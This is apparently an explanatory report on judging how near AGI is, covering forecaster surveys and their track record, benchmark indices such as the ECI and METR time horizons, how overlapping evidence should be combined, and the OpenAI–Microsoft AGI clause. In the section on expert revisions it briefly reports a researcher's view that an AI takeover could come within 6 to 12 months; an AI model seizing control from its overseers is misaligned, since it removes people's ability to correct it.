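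Other groups expect AGI much sooner than the LEAP panel does. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, from September 2026, found that most respondents expected "AGI-like systems" within a few years. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts for AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, moved from about 50 years away to about five. Wladawsky-Berger notes that industry leaders expected human-level AI between 2026 and 2029.

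| Group | When they answered | Milestone | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | Every task | 50% by 2047 |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | Nearly all non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | Nearly all non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
| National security practitioners | Published September 2026 | "AGI-like" systems | Mostly within a few years |
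| Metaculus users | By early 2026 | AGI as the site's questions define it | About five years |
| Company leaders | By late 2025 | Human-level AI | 2026–2029 |

Forecasts vary partly because surveys use different definitions and were conducted at different times, and partly because different people take part. Grace and colleagues checked for bias in participation and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. But in all three surveys, researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those with one from North America. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, so a question about AGI probably attracts people who already find it plausible.

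Forecasting platforms have an advantage over most surveys because they need written rules for deciding what happened and they score forecasts, so a careless forecaster eventually builds up a poor record. Prediction markets also let people bet money. But for a question about 2045, the score or payment comes too late to affect how carefully anyone answers today. The written rules also narrow the question, so a system might meet a platform's criteria by passing a list of tests and still be of no use to employers in most jobs.

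Company leaders know about unreleased models, but they also have to attract investors and staff, and people who think AGI is far off are less likely to start a company to build it. A statement against the speaker's interests deserves more weight. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says those companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and asks the US government to support the development of tools for deliberately slowing progress. Such tools could cost the signers' employers money. Only people who agreed with the statement signed it, so the count doesn't show what the typical employee thinks.

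Some forecasts can't be scored because the forecaster didn't define AGI. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the nine predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027", and Jason Lee (2026) points out in a Korean analysis, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, that he gave no definition. Benaich grades his own predictions a year later, and without a definition he could grade this one either way. His other predictions are more precise. Of the previous year's ten, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

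### How accurate forecasters have been

Experts' forecasts for general AI have moved closer, contrary to the common complaint that AGI is always the same distance away. If the distance were constant, each survey's date would be later than the last by the number of years between them. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 and found a median date of around 2040 to 2050 for a 50% chance of machines that could do most human professions. Thirteen years later, the LEAP experts' date was within that range, though for a different definition. In the AI Impacts surveys, HLMI was forecast to be 45 years away in 2016, about 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023.

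The complaint has more merit for narrower tasks. Researchers later forecast more distant dates for 15 of the 18 milestones that AI Impacts asked about in 2016.

No one can yet score a forecast of AGI itself, but many forecasts of AI performance on particular tests can now be checked. In 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 of the tournament's questions by mid-2025. It found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and that both groups underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists results on the general-knowledge test MMLU, the mathematics test MATH and the reading test QuALITY among the surprises,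 and reports that superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most.

Forecasts for 2025 were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median answers in one survey with what happened. The table adds some forecasts from the LEAP panel.

| Forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
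| Cybench (computer security), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Longest METR 80% horizon, end of 2026 (LEAP experts) | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

The LEAP experts forecast METR's horizon within the three weeks before METR published the 3.1-hour result. They also gave a 50% chance that a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, while superforecasters gave the same chance by 2028. If 80% horizons are still about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, METR's 27-hour result puts the best model's 80% horizon at over five hours in November 2026. At the recent growth rate, it would then reach eight hours in early 2027.

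Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares how well different groups forecast AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have given fairly accurate forecasts.

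Todd also underestimated the pace of progress. As a LEAP panelist in August 2025, Todd predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. Models reached 40% a year before that date and 94% by September 2026. The 94% score is partly due to Epoch AI's corrections to the benchmark, but models had reached 40% before those corrections.

Todd explains that progress had sped up in 2024, and nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last. Many forecasts therefore fell between the old trend and the new one. The misses are less independent than they look, because one wrong guess about the trend would lead a forecaster to underestimate growth in mathematics ability, programming ability and revenue. Fast progress also makes anyone who habitually predicts it look accurate. Company leaders would have looked much worse if the trend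 had slowed, even if they had made their forecasts in the same way.

The largest forecasting error concerned famous problems in mathematics. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In the 2023 researcher survey, the forecast for AI solving a long-standing problem of this kind was 27 years, or 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. Todd reports that the median in AI Impacts' next survey, in December 2024, was later, at about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert in 2025 saw a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 and the Riemann hypothesis in November.

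An early success doesn't contradict a 60% chance by 2040. To judge the forecast, one has to ask how likely it made a solution by autumn 2026. The quarter of experts who were most confident about AI gave a forecast of 81%, Wladawsky-Berger reports, and the least confident quarter 30%. If the chance was the same every year from mid-2025 to the end of 2040, these figures imply:

| Group of experts | Chance by 2040 | Implied chance by September 2026 |
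|---|---|---|
| Most confident quarter | 81% | 13% |
| Median | 60% | 7% |
| Least confident quarter | 30% | 3% |

The event surprised all three, but the most confident quarter of forecasters had given it about four times the probability that the least confident quarter had. Someone who had trusted both groups equally should now give the more confident group about 80% of the weight on questions of this kind. Like other results in mathematics, this one applies only partly to jobs such as managing an office.

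Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that none has appeared. They have underestimated what AI can do in tests, but that record gives much less reason to move forecasts of economic change earlier by the same amount.

### What experts add

Like the AI Futures Project, others moved their dates after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030 and that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months, while many others remained sceptical. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, brought the revisions to a wider audience with a headline about superintelligence "as soon as next year". A reader who updates on METR's findings and then again on each of these people's revisions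 counts the same evidence several times.

Most survey respondents have seen the benchmark scores, the time horizons and the news, and the dates they give for AGI summarise what they make of this evidence. The summary can help readers who don't have time to study the evidence themselves, but it gives other readers new evidence only to the extent that respondents know something beyond it.

Researchers know things that rarely appear in print, such as which experiments failed, which weaknesses have resisted years of effort, and how well unreleased models perform. A single forecast date doesn't reveal this knowledge, so the written reasons behind it are more useful. The LEAP panelists had supplied 1.7 million words of these reasons by the first report. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey of more than 4,000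 researchers in over 90 countries. The survey team likewise valued the answers for showing how people close to the technology see its risks, not as predictions.

Disagreement among experts suggests that the available evidence does not settle how near AGI is. In the first LEAP report, differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. Sarma and colleagues note that even people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

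A median date of 2050 is only weak evidence that AGI is far away. In December 2024, the median researcher thought that AI would take 30 years to solve a problem like the Riemann hypothesis, but it did so in less than two. Researchers could likewise predict that AGI is decades away shortly before it arrives. This mistake doesn't show that AGI is about to arrive, because researchers would also give distant dates if it were distant.

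Forecasts checked within a year or two can show whose judgement to trust on similar questions, but they are a less certain guide to who will be right about AGI. Predicting next year's benchmark scores mostly requires knowing the trend, whereas predicting when AGI will arrive also requires judging how hard the remaining problems are, and no forecaster has a scored record on that.

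## Putting the evidence on a common standard

By late 2026, the evidence about AGI included a time horizon of 27 hours, a 41.3% success rate on freelance projects, a 19% shortfall in junior employment and a median expert forecast of 2050. These figures have no common unit, and they compare AI with different people, such as METR's contractors, Upwork freelancers or professionals at the 90th percentile. They also relate to different definitions of AGI, so a result that matters a lot under an economic definition may hardly matter under Chollet's. Getting a single answer requires converting the figures to a common standard, and each conversion adds assumptions.

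### Scales without equal steps

An ordinal scale, such as finishing positions in a race, puts things in order without showing how far apart they are. On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts. Going from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase as going from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so a runner who covers 100 metres in 10 seconds is twice as fast as one who takes 20.

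Claims that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down need at least an interval scale, on which equal differences in score represent equal differences in capability. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability meets this standard. Test scores are a ratio scale for the number of questions answered correctly, since six right answers are 50% more than four. But a pupil who gets six right is not 50% better at mathematics than one who gets four, and the same is true of AI models.

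Time horizons look more promising because hours have a true zero, but the relative size of two advances still depends on whether the axis is linear or logarithmic. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, at 719. Lewis points out that if capability were proportional to the horizon, that one update (426 minutes) would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5 (293 minutes). On a logarithmic axis, where every doubling counts the same, the update was 1.3 doublings, compared with 2.3 for the step from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (59 minutes) to Opus 4.5. The update was therefore nearly twice as large as that earlier step on a linear axis, but only slightly more than half as large on a logarithmic one.

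Lewis suggests that the exponential growth of time horizons may reflect how long tasks take people more than how fast AI is improving. The time a person needs rises steeply as a task gets harder for them. A doctoral student might answer in an hour a question that would take someone else weeks with a textbook, but few would call the student hundreds of times as capable. If human times generally behave this way, steady improvement in a model would produce exponential growth in its horizon.

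Even without equal steps, these measures can rank models. They can also support a forecast of when models will complete month-long tasks, which requires no view about how much more capable such models would be. But the shape of a curve is unreliable evidence about capability in general, because it depends on the choice of axis. If the best horizon doubles every year, progress is accelerating when measured in hours, steady when measured in doublings, and slowing on an axis where each doubling counts for less than the last.

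### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to put many benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model should score 50%. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. For example, WeirdML and an ARC-AGI test both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and the ARC-AGI test's is 0.21.

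| Model's ECI | Expected WeirdML score | Expected ARC-AGI score |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model at 150 is 4.6 points above the difficulty of ARC-AGI. Multiplying by 0.21 gives 0.966, and 1 / (1 + e^(−0.966)) is 72%.

In practice, Epoch AI knows only the scores and has to infer the other values from them. A score of 72% on ARC-AGI suggests an ECI of about 150. If the same model scores 49% on WeirdML, that score alone suggests 145. The software searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores together. It can compare two models that took different tests, as long as enough other models took both tests. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

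The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but GPT-5 scored 2.65 on the original scale, so the 15% gap between the two scores does not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. No point on the scale represents AGI, or even an average person, because the calculation uses only the scores of AI models.

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that the steps are equal only because the formula makes them so. With a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% on a test and going from 73% to 88% each count as one unit of capability. Ho and colleagues also tried a formula in which scores rise in a straight line between 0% and 100%. It fitted the data about equally well, but on that scale the first step is about one and a half times as large as the second. Lewis accepts that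 this choice makes little difference to the overall trend.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe what a model can do. Claude models did better than their index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Developers can also raise a model's index by training it for the benchmarks the index uses. The index doesn't always show which of two models is better, because their intervals can overlap. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9).

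### A test for acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML. For each measure, it tried eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked the predictions against later results, then added a data point and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their accuracy over the following six months, a criterion it had chosen beforehand. This method penalises curves that match the past only because they are flexible.

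Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best on the first three measures, while a single line was best for WeirdML. Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line on that measure means a constant doubling time, and the result implies that the doubling time became shorter. Several other curves that rise faster than a straight line also did well, and Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate. Curves that fit the past equally well can give very different dates for a distant threshold, so the test is better evidence of acceleration than of when AGI will arrive.

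The size of the acceleration depends on the scale. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that growth became 90% faster on the ECI in April 2024, but only 40% faster on METR's time horizon that October.

Lewis doubts that these measures confirm one another. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and reasoning, as developers began to train reasoning models. The index may have risen faster partly because its tests shifted towards what the new models did best. Benchmarks released since 2024 also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier benchmarks. The formula corrects for steeper slopes, but only if scores on every benchmark follow a curve of the same basic shape.

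METR's original tasks may have produced a similar effect. About a quarter were single actions that take a person seconds, and most of the rest had many steps, so small gains in accuracy per step raised success much more on the multi-step tasks. Progress appeared to speed up at about the time models had mastered the short tasks. WeirdML, a benchmark with a shallow slope, showed no acceleration, as expected if Lewis's explanation is right.

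Lewis calls this case far from conclusive, because the data would look much the same if models really had improved faster. The case also addresses only the change in 2024, not the further acceleration METR reported in 2026. Still, a forecaster who has already accounted for the acceleration in the ECI should adjust only slightly further for the acceleration in time horizons.

### Combining evidence that overlaps

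The forecaster in the earlier example started with a 20% chance that AGI was near, or odds of 1 to 4. She then saw a result three times as likely if AGI was near as if it was far, which raised her estimate to 43%. Suppose she now sees another result with the same likelihood ratio. If the two are independent, she multiplies by three again:

1/4 × 3 × 3 = 9/4

Odds of 9 to 4 are a probability of 9/13, or 69%. But if the second result only repeats the first, as when two newspapers report the same test, she has learned nothing new and should stay at 43%.

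Most real cases are in between. The first result left 12 near worlds and 16 far ones out of her original 100. Suppose the second result is a high score on a related test, which a system that passed the first would probably also pass. It appears in 90% of the remaining near worlds and 60% of the remaining far ones. That leaves 10.8 near worlds and 9.6 far ones, and her estimate rises to 53%. For each new observation, she therefore needs to estimate how many times more likely it is if AGI is near than if it is far, given everything she has already seen.

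Counting several reports of the same result as independent evidence can quickly lead to large errors. Five independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of three, would raise her estimate from 20% to 98%, but five reports of one such result would raise it only to 43%.

Many of the usual kinds of evidence about AGI overlap:

- The ECI accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons in Ho and colleagues' data. Both rely heavily on software tasks.
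- Experts read benchmark results and METR's reports before they answer surveys.
- The AI Futures Project moved its dates because of METR's assessment of Anthropic, which relied partly on Anthropic's version of the ECI.
- Flat employment and flat productivity can both result from slow adoption, so they aren't two separate signs that AI lacks ability.

Sarma and colleagues write that forecasts from surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all shifted to earlier dates, and that agreement between independent methods strengthens the signal. Agreement strengthens it only to the extent that the methods are independent. Survey respondents and market bettors have often read the computing forecasts, and both groups saw ChatGPT, as did the people who build the computing models.

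Evidence deserves more weight when it comes from separate sources. Paying clients' judgments of finished work, for example, depend much less on METR's choice of tasks than another software benchmark does. Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if they also refer to the same definition of AGI. A strong result under the charter's definition and another under Chollet's support different hypotheses.

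### Attempts at a public verdict

A week after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, the AGI Society published a table comparing the model's results with tests of general intelligence that researchers had proposed over the decades. The tests include Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to converse like a person, and the Lovelace test, in which it has to create something its designers can't explain from its design. The table's only evidence on these two tests comes from earlier GPT models. Other tests involve robots, autonomous driving or scientific discovery.

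The comparison shows how much was still untested, but it can't settle whether Astra is AGI because researchers have never agreed which tests count or how many a system must pass. The Society also lists scores that OpenAI reported, including 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 72.6% on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Astra looks either close to AGI or less than halfway there, depending on which of these tests a reader considers essential.

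Marcus and Brundage (2024), in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, chose their tests in advance. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet at odds of 10 to 1 on ten tasks. These include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discovery, both with little or no human help. Another is translating arbitrary mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check. They agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality.

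According to the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus said in September 2026 that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten tasks. The Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI that November, and judges could reasonably disagree about whether the proof counts as a Nobel-calibre discovery made with little or no human help. AI has also translated several major proofs into Lean, but the task calls for "arbitrary" proofs, which is a higher standard than a few well-chosen ones. Writing the tasks down early stops either side from replacing a task that AI has completed, but judgements like these still have to be made later.

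Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks describe something closer to superintelligence. Very few people could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Completing eight of the tasks would therefore be very strong evidence of AGI under most definitions, but failing to do so would be weak evidence against it, because a system could do most office jobs better than people and still fail.

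RAND's two triggers for reassessing long timelines are AI completing software projects that last several weeks and the automation of more than half of AI research. Neither is meant to establish whether AGI exists. Two working weeks is 80 hours, about 1.6 doublings beyond METR's figure of 27 hours. At the recent rate, models would reach 80 hours in about May 2027.

That date assumes a 50% success rate, which the RAND report doesn't specify. The research trigger is even vaguer. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers give them, but this doesn't measure the share of all research that AI has automated. An agency could easily argue for months about whether either condition had been met.

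### Who decides

Aguilera Briones proposes auditing a definition of AGI as well as the evidence. The audit covers who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system qualifies, which outsiders can check, and who may change the threshold. A definition is less suitable as a public standard if its author profits from it, much like a safety rule written by the company it regulates, though the profit doesn't make the definition wrong. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese analysis, observes that the people who set the best-known standards are also trying to build the systems that would meet them.

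OpenAI's contract with Microsoft shows why these questions matter. Their 2019 agreement defined AGI almost exactly as OpenAI's charter does, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a news brief about a trial exhibit. Reaching AGI would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology, and Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

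| Date | Test for AGI | Who decided | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| 2023 | Reportedly, the ability to earn early investors about $100 billion | OpenAI | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| October 2025 | Not published | OpenAI, subject to approval by an expert panel | Microsoft's exclusivity, its access to research methods and its share of revenue |
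| April 2026 | None in the published terms | Nobody | Nothing; the main rights and payments have fixed end dates |

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes the profit test, citing press reports of documents OpenAI gave to investors. The test was easier to apply than the charter's definition, but it did not measure whether a company had built AGI. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product, or build AGI and lose most of the profit to competitors.

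The companies' own statements confirm the later changes. OpenAI (2025) announced in October that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI, but its share of OpenAI's revenue would end once the panel verified AGI. This was an improvement by the audit's standards, since OpenAI could no longer certify its own claim. But The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies didn't say who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use.

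In February 2026, the companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition and process were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). Two months later, they amended the agreement again, and OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison infers that the clause is no longer in force. In September, Brockman said that the term no longer had any contractual effect, which supports this inference.

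In seven years, two companies with billions of dollars at stake tried at least two definitions of AGI and an expert panel, and ended up with terms with fixed dates, which don't require anyone to recognise AGI. The change doesn't show that AGI is impossible to define, because the companies may have had many commercial reasons for preferring fixed dates.

### What to settle before testing

A public standard would have to settle several choices before anyone saw the results. Earlier sections show how much each choice can matter.

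| Choice | How much it has mattered |
|---|---|
| Definition | GPT-5.2 Pro matched or beat experts in 74% of comparisons on GDPval, while the best agent passed 4% of freelance projects |
| Human baseline | METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the software |
| Harness | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Reliability | The best models answered 96% to 98% of easy questions correctly, but passed only 86% of question families when they had to be right every time |
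| Cost | Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 run cost about $340 a game, compared with about $13 for a human tester |
| Who tests | An AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's freelance projects, while people passed 6.3% |

The LEAP forecasting panel's definition sets the human baseline, the share of tasks and the maximum cost. To turn it into a test, someone would still have to list the tasks, specify what tools and memory the system gets, and decide how often it must succeed. A system that beats professionals on average but makes a ruinous error once a month might pass or fail depending on the required success rate.

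Independent testers would also need secret tasks, enough money to pay skilled people to provide a fair comparison, and the right to publish. Without that right, outsiders can't check the testers' conclusions, as with METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments and charities fund permanent testing organisations outside the leading AI companies.

A standard also needs a rule for how it can be revised. Epoch AI had to correct or remove 42% of the original FrontierMath problems, so a ban on revisions would leave mistakes in place. But if a developer or a critic can change the threshold after seeing a score, setting it in advance achieves little. One solution is to let an independent body correct errors, publish scores under both the original and corrected versions, and save any tougher requirements for the next edition.

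### Several indicators or one number

A single index makes it easier to compare models and spot changes in a trend. It also makes cherry-picking harder, since a commentator with twenty indicators can nearly always find three that support a forecast. But no set of weights suits everyone. A labour ministry needs to know whether firms can do without experienced staff, while a safety team needs to know whether AI can carry out its own research. Neither can learn this from the ECI, and averaging it with employment figures would only make the result harder to interpret.

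Sarma and colleagues favour tracking several imperfect signals over looking for one definitive measure. They suggest signals such as time horizons, scores on private benchmarks and AI researchers' accounts of how much AI helps them. They think yearly reviews would be too slow if AGI could arrive this decade.

*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, a forum post from early 2025, is an early example of how such a list can work. It described a slow and a fast path to AI that could replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. On the fast path, there would be major progress on many indicators in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026.

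By late 2026, several of those signs had appeared. Models had reached near-perfect scores on very hard mathematics tests, agents could finish tasks that take people many hours, and spending on data centres was still growing quickly. Other signs, such as learning continuously from experience or adapting to a workplace as a new employee would, had not clearly appeared. The list does not show when AGI will arrive, but it does show that learning on the job is a gap to test next, which a rising average score would have hidden.

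To limit cherry-picking, whoever keeps such a list should publish it in advance, state what result on each indicator would count for or against a short timeline, and report every result. They should also group indicators that depend on the same tasks or data, so that readers don't count one advance in programming as four separate pieces of evidence.
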